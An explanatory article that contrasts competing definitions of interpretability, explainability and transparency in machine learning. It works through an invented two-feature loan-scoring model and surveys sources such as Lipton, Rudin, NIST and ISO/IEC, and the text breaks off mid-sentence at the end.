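# Interpretability, explainability, transparency and accountability in machine learning: what each term means and how they differ

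## An automated loan refusal and the terms needed to discuss it

Interpretability, explainability, transparency and accountability describe what people may want to know about, or demand of, a machine learning system that makes or shapes decisions. Machine learning fits a program to past examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Banks use such programs to score applicants for credit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and schools to flag pupils who may fail an exam. Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers use the four terms, often with overlapping meanings. Their disagreements are easier to follow using one example decision that is small enough to work out by hand.

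### An invented refusal

Suppose a lender uses a program to estimate the risk that an applicant will fail to repay. The lender, the applicant and every number in the case are invented. The program takes two yes/no facts as its input. L is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the applicant's credit record shows a missed payment and 0 otherwise. The risk score is then

score = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10M + 0.30LM

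Everyone starts at 0.10. A low income adds 0.20 and a missed payment adds 0.10. The last term adds another 0.30 only for someone with both, because L times M is otherwise 0. Two yes/no facts combine in four ways, so the program can produce only four scores.

| Low income (L) | Missed payment (M) | Score | Outcome with a cut-off of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | loan granted |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | loan granted |
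| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | loan granted |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | loan refused |

The applicant has a low income and a missed payment on her record. She scores 0.70. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.40, so it refuses her.

The formula is the *model*, the trained function that turns an input, such as an applicant's data, into an *output*, such as a risk score. L and M are its *features*, the pieces of information it takes in. "Trained" means that a procedure set the four numbers in the formula from records of past loans. Four numbers are enough to match the default rates of four groups of past borrowers exactly, so 0.70 could be the share of borrowers with a low income and a missed payment who defaulted.

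Real scoring models have more features than the invented one but can work in a similar way. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text from 2007), a chapter in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for its bank examiners, describes application scoring as adding up points for items such as income, length of employment and time at the current address. Most real scores only rank people from safer to riskier, and a lender has to compare them with actual repayment before reading them as probabilities, a step left out of the invented example.

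The formula outputs only a number, and a separate rule turns that number into a refusal. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, explains that training usually produces a model that predicts an output for a new input, and that to fully automate a decision, someone then feeds that output into a *decision rule*. His example is a spam filter that discards any message whose predicted chance of being spam exceeds some threshold. The lender's decision rule is the cut-off at 0.40.

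### The rest of the decision system

The company that supplies the lender with credit records copied the missed payment from another person's record into the applicant's. The lender lowered the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.40 last month. A caseworker may override the score but rarely does.

If any one of these facts had been different, she could have got the loan under the same formula. With a correct record she would have M = 0 and a score of 0.30, which is under the cut-off. Under last month's cut-off of 0.75 she would have got the loan even with the false record, as would every other applicant, because the highest possible score is 0.70. A caseworker who checked the record could have approved her anyway.

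The *decision system* is the model together with its data sources, decision rule, human reviewers, appeal route and the organisation that runs it. The extra parts of the invented case all have counterparts in real lending. One common credit report error is a *mixed file*, which combines two consumers' information, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) guide *What are common credit report errors that I should look for*. ProPublica (2026) reported a related error, in which the credit report of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, listed $240,000 of student debt that belonged to her ex-husband. Her credit score fell by roughly 85 points as a result. The loan's account manager confirmed that she did not owe the debt, but the three big credit bureaus, the companies that collect and sell these records, still refused to remove it, and she sued them.

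A model can also calculate correctly and still give the wrong output for a person because someone mistyped their data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. If the people typing in the data make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, more than half of all completed forms will contain at least one. (With exactly 130 inputs and independent mistakes, the figure is about 73 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for a model with two inputs.)

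The lowered cut-off is a deliberate choice, not a mistake. Banks choose their cut-offs to balance the revenue from extra loans against the losses from extra defaults, and the FDIC manual describes moving the cut-off as one of the most common and easiest ways to keep losses on target. In the manual, a high score means a safe borrower, so a cautious bank raises its cut-off. The invented lender lowers its cut-off instead because its high scores mean risky borrowers.

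Large institutions change such rules too. Fannie Mae, the US company that buys home loans from lenders, uses an automated program to assess whether a loan is eligible. Until November 2025, the program required a credit score of at least 620. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced that, for loan files created from 16 November, a minimum standard based on the program's own assessment of credit risk would replace that requirement. A borrower with a score of 610 could therefore fail the credit score requirement one day and be assessed under the new standard the next, even if nothing about the borrower had changed.

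How often people override a score varies. The FDIC manual tells examiners to expect "considerable caution" with overrides, because a bank that makes many of them might as well have no cut-off. In business lending, however, *Managers versus Machines* (2022) found that bank managers' final risk ratings differed substantially from those a scoring algorithm proposed, although the differences shrank over time. The invented caseworker who seldom intervenes is therefore plausible, but staff with the power to override a score may use it often.

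Authors differ on what counts as part of the system. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, include the models, training data, interface and documentation in the machine learning system, and place the people around it in a wider "ecosystem". In their loan application example, staff who deal with customers operate the system and pass on its result, but may have had no say in the decision. Tomsett and colleagues treat more senior employees as the real decision-makers, because they have already decided what should follow from each result. Earlier applicants supplied the data, perhaps without knowing it, and a regulator or ombudsman may investigate later.

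### Explaining one score or the whole model

The applicant will probably ask why she was refused, while someone checking the lender for discrimination will want to know how the model treats applicants in general. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call these two kinds of knowledge *local* and *global*. Local knowledge concerns the reasons for a specific decision, and their example is a rejected loan application. Global knowledge concerns general patterns, and they suggest it matters more for detecting bias or for scientific understanding.

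In the invented case a local explanation might read: "Your income is low and your record shows a missed payment, and the model treats that combination as much riskier than either fact alone." The table of four scores is a global explanation, and a complete one. Anyone who has the table can work out the local explanation for any applicant. The reverse does not hold. Knowing why one person scored 0.70 does not reveal that a missed payment adds only 0.10 for someone on a higher income, while for her it adds 0.40. (Dividing her 0.70 between the two features is a further problem, and it takes a calculation with assumptions of its own.)

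In larger models the two can differ much more. Rudin gives the example of a model that refuses a loan if any one of a list of conditions holds, such as a short credit history together with at least one bad past account, or at least four bad past accounts. The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but a refused client needs to see only one that applies to her, because any one is enough for refusal. She would then have an accurate explanation of her own refusal but know very little about how the model treats other applicants.

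Explaining the score only partly explains the refusal. The two features account for the 0.70, but the refusal also depends on the cut-off. Someone with the same data would have got the loan five weeks ago, because the lender has since moved the cut-off. A local explanation can still help the applicant. If it mentions a missed payment and she has never missed one, she has something to contest. Lipton gives this as one of the ordinary reasons for wanting an explanation, since the person affected may be able to overturn a decision by challenging a flawed premise behind it.

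### Two senses of "black box"

People often call a model a *black box* when they cannot see how it reaches its outputs. Rudin distinguishes two situations that the phrase covers. In the first, the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, even if every number in it can be inspected. Rudin puts most deep learning models, which are built from many layers of simple calculations, in this group. In the second, the function is proprietary and its owner keeps the internals secret. The word *opaque* is also used for both situations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that complexity makes a model opaque to everyone, whereas secrecy makes it opaque only to people without access.

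The invented model is about as simple as a model can be, but it is still a black box to the applicant if the lender withholds the formula. She could work out the formula if the lender let her submit four test applications and see the scores. The score for (L = 0, M = 0) gives the starting value, 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from the score for a low income alone gives 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and subtracting it from the score for a missed payment alone gives 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The extra amount for having both is 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, which completes the formula. An ordinary applicant gets one try and sees only "refused". Rudin points out that because simple models are so easy to reconstruct, companies have a reason to make secret models more complicated than they need to be. As a result, some models are both secret and too complicated to understand.

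Real credit scoring models can be secret without being very complex. The company behind the widely used FICO score trains its credit models with logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple statistical method, and Lipton notes that it cites interpretability as a reason. Yet the details of credit bureau scores are mostly confidential, according to the FDIC manual. Vendors sometimes decline to share key formulas or program code even with the banks that buy their models. Rudin believes that COMPAS is also secret but fairly simple.

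The remedies differ too. Publishing the invented model's formula would end its secrecy, and anyone who can add and multiply could then follow it. Publishing the numbers inside a large neural network would show readers which inputs it uses, but most still couldn't follow how it turns those inputs into a decision.

### Four questions

The case gives rise to four questions, which need different evidence and may have different people to answer them.

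1. Can anyone understand this model?
2. Why did it give this score?
3. How was the whole system built and run?
4. Who must answer if it was wrong?

Anyone with the formula can easily answer the questions about understanding the model and about the score. Both answers could be complete and correct without revealing the copied record, the new cut-off or the caseworker's unused power to override. People learn about those only by asking how the lender and its suppliers built the system and run it. Even a full account of that would not settle who has to answer for the refusal, because the record company made the error, the lender relied on the record and chose the cut-off, and the caseworker could have stepped in.

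Authors match the four words to the questions in different ways. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework that is now under revision, explainability concerns "how" a system made a decision and interpretability concerns "why". Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) reverse the two in *Transparent AI*. Specialists also confuse the terms. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) credited a definition of explainability to Doshi-Velez and Kim, and after publication they had to add a footnote acknowledging that it defined interpretability.

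## Competing definitions of interpretability, explainability and transparency

Kieser and colleagues understandably confused interpretability with explainability, since the definition of one can rely on the other. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, quotes Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present" output in terms a human can understand. Some authors treat the two terms as synonyms, and those who separate them draw the line in different places. Authors also disagree about transparency. Some use it to describe a model that people can follow, and others use it for the information that an organisation gives out about a whole system.

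### One concept or two

The computer scientist Tim Miller treats interpretability and explainability as equivalent in his 2017 review of what philosophers and social scientists know about explanation. He defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. By this definition, the refused applicant needs to understand that a low income and a missed payment together produced her score of 0.70, whether she learns this from the formula or from a letter.

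*GFGE* (Zhong, October 2026) finds this interchangeable use mainly in surveys and applied work, and describes two other camps. One holds that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, and that a model with visible workings explains its results by default. The other holds that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Zhong chose the literature to illustrate the range of views, so the review cannot show how many authors belong to each camp.

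Standards bodies have a practical reason to prefer a single term, since one regulation may require explainability and another interpretability or transparency. In their technical specification TS 6254, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025) complain of "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term. The specification is meant to help companies comply whichever term a regulation uses. It defines an AI system as explainable if the particular people it is meant for can understand why it behaves as it does.

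Explainability here covers both simple models and explanations added later. The specification lists "inherently interpretable components" and "post hoc interpretation" as technical approaches to it. The invented lender could therefore satisfy the definition with either its four-number formula or a good letter, if the intended audience understood the reasons for the refusal.

Practitioners disagree about whether interpretability and explainability differ. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in natural language processing and asked them to define and distinguish the two terms. Seven regarded them as interchangeable, and the others drew a clear distinction. Ten of the 15 said that explainability concerns a model's output, and ten said that interpretability concerns the model itself, including its inner workings.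 At least two people must have called the terms interchangeable and still given interpretability its own meaning, since seven and ten add up to more than 15.

The sample is too small and specialised to show how common each usage is. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 were interested, and found one more through a referral. They held all the interviews in English between December 2023 and September 2024, and they warn against generalising from their percentages. They report that practitioners used the terms more consistently than academic researchers, but they interviewed only five or six academics. The paper gives the split between industry and academia as ten to five in one place and nine to six in another. In the rest of the paper, they use "explainability" for both ideas.

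### Understandable by design or explained afterwards

Rudin distinguishes sharply between the two words. Broniatowski quotes her definition of an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is either useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. One such constraint is *monotonicity*, which means that raising a given input can only move the output in one direction. The invented formula meets this constraint because neither a low income nor a missed payment lowers a score.

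Rudin uses "explainable" for a black box with a second model built to explain it. The invented formula is not explainable in this sense, because nobody needs a second model to follow it. Suppose the lender replaced the formula with a large neural network and then fitted a short formula to imitate the network's scores. The short formula would make the network explainable but no more interpretable.

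Ramachandram and colleagues make much the same distinction. They call decision trees and linear regression "glass-box" models, meaning models that are understandable by design, and use "explainable AI" for the extra techniques that make more complex models understandable.

One difficulty with this division is that people also need explanations of simple models. The lender's formula does not help an applicant who is told only "refused". Zhong notes more generally that someone still has to communicate the relevant result of an interpretable model. In the March draft of TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) likewise note that people use post hoc explanations, which are produced by analysing a model after training, on models that are not opaque. This objection does not affect Rudin's advice on which kind of model to build.

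Lipton treats post hoc explanation as one kind of interpretability, while Rudin treats it as an alternative to interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton argues that the term covers several distinct ideas, and he sorts the properties that people have in mind into two groups. The first is transparency, or how the model works, for which he offers three tests. The second is post hoc explanation, which concerns what other information people can get from the model. A neural network that comes with useful explanations could therefore count as interpretable for Lipton but not for Rudin.

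Lipton points out that humans are interpretable only in the post hoc sense. If the caseworker had overridden the score, she could have given a reason, but nobody could have found that reason by examining her brain. The process by which a person makes a decision may differ from the one by which they explain it.

People also want interpretability for different purposes, and Lipton thinks much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. Calling the formula "interpretable" does not specify which purpose it serves. The lender may want to trust the model, but if trust means only confidence that the model predicts well, accuracy figures are enough and interpretability adds nothing. A researcher may want to know whether missing a payment causes people to default later, which the formula cannot show because training only finds associations in past records. A risk manager may worry that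 the model will stop working once applicants know what it measures. In Lipton's example, people can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which may make the scores worse at predicting repayment.

### Who has to understand

Lipton mostly writes about what people in general can understand. Tomsett and colleagues put the individual into the definition:

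- *Explainability* is the level to which a system can clarify the cause of its outputs.
- *Transparency* is the level to which the system provides information about its internal workings and the data that trained it.
- *Interpretability* is the level to which a particular agent, usually a person, gains this information and can make use of it.

Explainability and transparency are properties of the system, but interpretability also depends on who is looking, so the invented formula is more interpretable to some people than to others. An analyst at the lender can use the whole formula. The applicant has no access to it and would get more from a reason she can act on. Tomsett and colleagues expect applicants to want to know how to lower their risk scores, and add that lenders may fear this because an applicant who understands the system well might game it. The past borrowers whose records set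 the formula's four numbers never see a score, so an explanation of one is no use to them. They could learn how the lender has used their data only through transparency.

Tomsett and colleagues suspect that these levels could be measured. They consider their definition compatible with earlier work that measures interpretability by how well a person or machine performs a specific task. For the loan model, a tester might give applicants an explanation and count how many can then predict the outcome of a changed application. Zhong is more cautious and calls the definitions in *GFGE* working definitions, not measurement scales, because whether something is understandable depends on a person's task and background knowledge.

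Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, which may be a model, an event or another person's account. Explainability, in Zhong's definition, is the ability to put together an account of why something happened and pass it on, with the aim of helping someone understand it. One system can involve both interpreting, which is reading evidence, and explaining, which is conveying it.

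Zhong splits these activities further, with a separate definition for each step, and the refusal shows why that helps. An analyst at the lender first has to know what the inputs stand for. M = 1 means that the record company's file shows a missed payment, not that the applicant missed one. The analyst then has to understand the formula and, for a more complicated model, might run an additional analysis. After that, the analyst has to explain the score to the applicant, and the applicant has to understand the explanation. If the analyst understands the formula but writes a letter that means nothing to the applicant, then in Zhong's terms the model is interpretable to the analyst, but the explanation is not interpretable to the applicant.

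ISO/IEC separate the two activities similarly in their draft. They define an explanation as the result of expressing reasons in a way humans can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding them. A person can reach an interpretation through an explanation or directly by observation, as when the analyst reads the formula. Tomsett and colleagues define an interpretation more narrowly, as the understanding someone gains when presented with an explanation.

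The draft also distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies what actually affected the system's decision, from a *justification*, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it played any part. "You have a low income and a missed payment on file" is a rationale for the applicant's refusal. "Your existing debts are too large for you to afford this loan" might be a sufficient reason to refuse her, but the formula doesn't use her debts, so it could only be a justification. The draft allows an explanation to express either one, so an explanation that meets its definition may be true, clear and convincing without describing anything the model did.

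### Opposite uses of "how" and "why"

NIST assigns a question to each of the three words. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user. For the refused loan, the answers might look like this:

- *What happened:* the record company put someone else's missed payment in the applicant's file, the model gave her a score of 0.70, the lender's new cut-off turned the score into a refusal, and the caseworker did not intervene.
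- *How:* 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70, which is above 0.40.
- *Why:* the lender wants its loans repaid, and on the record it holds she looks too likely to default, so she should check that record.

NIST refers readers to Broniatowski for more on "how" and "why". He bases the distinction on psychology. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output. An interpretation is what the output means to a person, given the system's purpose and the person's own goals. His simplest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

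Broniatowski draws on *fuzzy-trace theory*, according to which people store information in several forms at once, from the exact details to a simple "gist", and prefer to decide using the least precise form that still makes a meaningful distinction. For example, someone planning a day at the beach might reduce a detailed forecast to "essentially no chance of rain". He concludes that detailed explanations suit developers who need to fix a system, but that interpretations serve most users better. He cites decades of experiments for the psychological theory, but only preliminary data for the distinction between interpreting and explaining.

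Broniatowski's main example also shows that the difference between explanation and interpretation can be small. An algorithm recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a home. The explanation might list the model's coefficients and show that the applicant's result falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history, which makes them look like a risk, and that they should establish one. Yet Broniatowski accepts that a human asked to *explain* the rejection might also answer that the applicant has no rental history, so the same fact can serve as either. He would tell them apart by asking whether a statement describes the process that led to the result or relates the result to the system's purpose, though a single sentence in an ordinary refusal letter may do both.

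Ramachandram and colleagues swap NIST's question words. They use interpretability for the question "How does the model function internally?" and explainability for the question of why the model made a particular decision. Their "how" is also broader, since it covers how the model works in general, while NIST's covers how a system made one decision. In the loan example, NIST's "how" is the sum that leads to 0.70, and theirs is the whole formula. Despite this difference in scope, the inner mechanism belongs to explainability in NIST's scheme and to interpretability in theirs.

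Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed sided with Ramachandram and colleagues, seeing interpretability as the more technical term and associating explainability with explaining a model to its end users. Broniatowski uses the terms the other way round, with explanations for technical staff and interpretations for everyone else. This disagreement could easily cause trouble in practice. If a manager asks for "explainability for our customers", an engineer who follows Broniatowski might send them a list of coefficients, while one who follows the interviewees would send them a short reason.

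NIST's definitions may change, because the institute is revising the framework they come from, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which affects how the three terms differ. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

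### Transparency of a model or of a system

Broniatowski's collection of definitions includes one from Gilpin and colleagues, who consider an explanation good when people "can no longer keep asking why". If the refused applicant were told that her record shows a missed payment, she would ask why it does, and the model's formula would not contain the answer. She would need information about the record company, which only some definitions of transparency cover.

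Lipton leaves it out and treats transparency as a property of the model and its training procedure, one that involves some understanding of how the model works. The invented formula easily qualifies, because anyone who has it can follow every step. The copied record doesn't change this, because it affects only what goes into the formula.

Tomsett and colleagues describe their definition of transparency as similar to Lipton's, but theirs requires a system to provide information about its workings, whereas Lipton's requires people to be able to make sense of them. If a company published every number inside a huge neural network, the network would become highly transparent about its workings in Tomsett and colleagues' sense but remain as opaque as before in Lipton's.

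Standards bodies define transparency more broadly. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terminology, counts a system as transparent if "appropriate information" about it reaches the stakeholders who need it, according to the definition reproduced in the draft of TS 6254. This information can include the system's limitations, design choices and assumptions, data sources and procedures for labelling data. ISO/IEC add that disclosing some aspects of a system can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. People can therefore disagree about which information is "appropriate". For example, a loan applicant could argue that she needs to know where her record came from, while the lender could argue that its formula is confidential.

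NIST's definition has a similar scope, from design decisions and training data to who made decisions after the system went into use, and when. One difference is that NIST's definition concerns how far information is *available* to the people who interact with a system, while the ISO/IEC definition concerns whether someone has *communicated* it. If the lender described its cut-off on a web page that no applicant ever found, the information would be available to applicants, but the lender would arguably not have communicated it to them.

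The broad definitions of transparency leave unclear where the system ends. ISO/IEC defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions. A lender's scoring software clearly fits, but a caseworker who can override the score is not obviously part of an engineered system. The lender might therefore describe its software thoroughly, leave out the caseworker, and reasonably claim to have met the definition of transparency. That claim is harder to make under NIST's definition, which explicitly includes end users' decisions.

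### A dispute over a "transparent" model

Suppose that the lender in this invented case replaces its formula and signs a contract for "a transparent model". The vendor delivers a neural network with two million parameters (numbers set during training), along with the program code and the past loan records used to train it. The lender's analysts cannot work out how the network arrives at a score, so the lender refuses to pay. The vendor replies that it has kept nothing secret.

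Each side can point to a published definition. The vendor has provided information about the model's workings and its training data, which is what Tomsett and colleagues mean by transparency. The lender expected a model that people could follow, which is what Lipton means by it. Under the draft of TS 6254, the vendor's model is an *opaque box* but not a *closed box*, although people call both a "black box". A closed box is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box does not hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form, and ISO/IEC remark that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible.

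The lender's compliance officer has a different complaint, which is about transparency as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it. She wants to know who collected the past loan records, what assumptions the vendor made, and for which borrowers the model works badly. Going back to the four-number formula would satisfy the analysts but would not give her this information.

The lender could have avoided all this by asking for three things separately. It could have required a model whose workings its own analysts can understand, which is one common sense of interpretability, and an account of each refusal that an applicant can understand, one common sense of explainability. It could also have listed the information it needed about data, design and limitations and named the people who should receive it, which comes close to transparency as ISO/IEC define it. The contract would also have to say how to check each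 requirement, for example by using file transfer records to confirm that a document was delivered and testing the analysts to find out whether they understand the model.

### The definitions side by side

The table sorts the definitions by what they describe, whether they depend on an audience, and whether they require understanding or only access. "Access" means that providing the information is enough, even if nobody understands it. Some entries involve judgement, particularly where an author offers alternatives. Most definitions of interpretability require understanding, while most definitions of transparency require only access, with Lipton's as the exception. Definitions of explainability are split between the two, which is one reason the word causes so much confusion.

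| Source | Term | What it describes | Depends on an audience? | Understanding or access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | interpretability and explainability, as synonyms | output | yes, an observer | understanding |
| Rudin | interpretability | model | partly, since being "useful to someone" is one way to qualify | usefulness, or a form that fits knowledge of the subject |
| Rudin | explainability | model | no | neither; someone must build a second model |
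| Lipton | interpretability | model and output | varies with the purpose | varies with the purpose |
| Lipton | transparency | model and its training procedure | only on people in general | understanding |
| Tomsett and colleagues | interpretability | system | yes, a particular agent | understanding and use |
| Tomsett and colleagues | explainability | output | no | access |
| Tomsett and colleagues | transparency | model and training data | no | access |
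| Zhong | interpretability | data, model, output or an explanation | yes, an observer | understanding |
| Zhong | explainability | output | yes, a recipient | access to an account intended to be understandable |
| NIST | interpretability | output | yes, the user | understanding |
| NIST | explainability | the system's mechanisms | no | access |
| NIST | transparency | system | yes, people who interact with it | access |
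| Ramachandram and colleagues | interpretability | model | only on people in general | understanding |
| Ramachandram and colleagues | explainability | output | only on people in general | access to understandable reasons |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | explainability | system | yes, a given audience | understanding |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | transparency | system | yes, relevant stakeholders | access |

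## Interpretability: what it takes for a person to understand one model

In its working sense, interpretability is how well a given person can understand the way a model turns inputs into outputs. Judging it requires a trained model, a particular person and a task. A person who understands the model should be able to do something they couldn't do before, such as predict its output for a new applicant, trace an output back through the calculation, or correct a fault.

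Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that researchers cannot change or measure interpretability directly, but can change things that may affect it, such as the number of features, and then measure how well people do a task. The right task depends on the person's job. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), engineers who put a model into use have to debug it, as the invented lender's analyst might, while end users such as the caseworker have to decide whether to override an output.

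### Lipton's three tests

Lipton gives three tests for what he calls transparency. A model passes the first, *simulatability*, if a person can use the input and the model's numbers to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan formula passes because it needs only a short sum.

The second test is *decomposability*, which requires every input, number and calculation to have a meaning that someone can put into words. The loan formula passes this too. The 0.20, for instance, is what a low income adds for someone with no missed payment. But Lipton warns that such meanings are fragile. In his example, the number that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Something similar can happen to the loan formula. If the four groups of past borrowers were the same size and the lender retrained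 the model on income alone, the formula would become 0.15 + 0.35L. The number attached to a low income would rise from 0.20 to 0.35, although the borrowers would be the same people.

*Algorithmic transparency*, the third test, concerns the training procedure. Only one set of numbers makes the loan formula match the default rates of the four groups, so anyone who repeats the procedure on the same records will get the same formula. Lipton points out that we can prove that training a linear model will reach a single solution even on data nobody has seen yet, which gives some reassurance to a lender that retrains its model automatically.

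Now suppose the lender uses a decision tree with about a thousand nodes. About 500 are yes/no questions, which lead to other nodes, and about 500 are end points that give a score. If the tree is evenly balanced, no applicant has to answer more than nine questions, because nine yes/no answers can lead to 512 different places. The applicant could follow her own path in a minute or two. But nobody could keep all 500 questions in mind. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two.

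Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single output. The balanced tree is too large to be simulatable in the first sense, but it is simulatable in the second because each output takes little work. A very lopsided tree could fail both tests, since its longest path might contain nearly 500 questions.

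The tree passes the decomposability test only if its questions make sense to a person, as in "Is the applicant's income below $20,000?" It fails if they are questions like "Is variable 37 above 0.2?" Even a plain question is harder to interpret deep in the tree, where it applies only to people with one particular series of earlier answers.

Algorithmic transparency is also doubtful. Many methods build a tree greedily, adding whichever question helps most at that moment instead of looking for the best tree overall. The steps are easy to describe, but Rudin notes that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The tree's thousand nodes might therefore reflect how the lender trained it more than they reflect the borrowers.

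Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Other authors have changed Lipton's tests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. That seems too strong for Lipton's versions. If the lender renamed L and M as x₁ and x₂ and told nobody what they stood for, people could still do the sum but couldn't say what any part of it meant. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" for understanding how a model produces an output, whereas Lipton uses it for understanding how training produces the model. The tree does much better on the 2020 version than on Lipton's.

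### Models built to be understood

Some training methods produce only models that people have a good chance of understanding. One such model is a *scoring system*, which gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. People made scoring systems by hand long before machine learning, and Rudin traces them back to a 1928 system for predicting whether people would violate parole.

Rudin gives a modern example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A person can get up to three points for prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. The total corresponds to a risk:

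| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age, for a score of 2 and a risk of 73.1 per cent. At 45, the same person would score 0 and have a risk of 26.9 per cent. The percentages come from the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), but users only need the table.

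An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the facts and the points. It considers only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and looks for the points that minimise

prediction error + λ × number of facts used

The value of λ sets how much accuracy the designers will give up to drop one fact. In a simpler version that counts wrong predictions, λ = 0.01 means the model uses an extra fact only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard for computers because there are so many combinations of whole numbers. It is also hard for people. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand.

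An *additive model* allows more detail. Each feature has its own curve, which shows how much the feature adds to the output at each value, and the model adds up the results. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, used one to predict how many bikes people would hire in a given hour from six features:

bikes = β₀ + f₁(temperature) + f₂(wind speed) + … + f₆(time of day)

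Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve learned from data. Someone who wants to know how temperature affects the prediction can look at its curve and ignore the other five.

The drawback of this simplicity is that a strictly additive model can't treat a combination as worse than the sum of its parts. The loan formula does that with its 0.30LM term. If the lender used an additive formula instead, and the four groups of past borrowers were again the same size, the closest fit (by least squares) would be 0.025 + 0.35L + 0.25M. Each of the four scores would be wrong by 0.075. For example, the refused applicant would score 0.625 instead of 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.40, however, every decision would stay the same.

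### Rudin's case for using them

Rudin wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of a black box with a separate explanation. The explanation must be wrong somewhere unless it matches the black box perfectly, in which case it could replace the black box. The people responsible also have to troubleshoot both the black box and the model that explains it if something goes wrong.

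Rudin's most practical point is that people who can see a model can notice what information it lacks. COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they would notice the omission if they could see the model.

People who can see how a model works can also spot a pattern that is real in the data but dangerous to act on. Lipton recounts a case in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, since the asthma patients did survive more often. In an additive model, a doctor could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and object.

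Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies find it harder to profit from them. She thinks the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model when the stakes are high. She suggests a rule that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule she suggests would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem.

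### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Such a rule would achieve little if interpretable models were usually much less accurate. Rudin calls the belief in a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something. One of her examples uses only age, sex and number of past offences. Its three rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses far more inputs. In a 2018 credit scoring competition that FICO sponsored, an additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes.

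She also gives a theoretical reason. Limited data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models will be about equally accurate. Rudin calls this collection the *Rashomon set* and argues that if it is large, it probably includes a simple model. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given problem. Rudin helped develop both the three-rule model and the prize-winning credit model, so comparisons by other researchers are useful.

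Recent comparisons mostly find a small cost or none:

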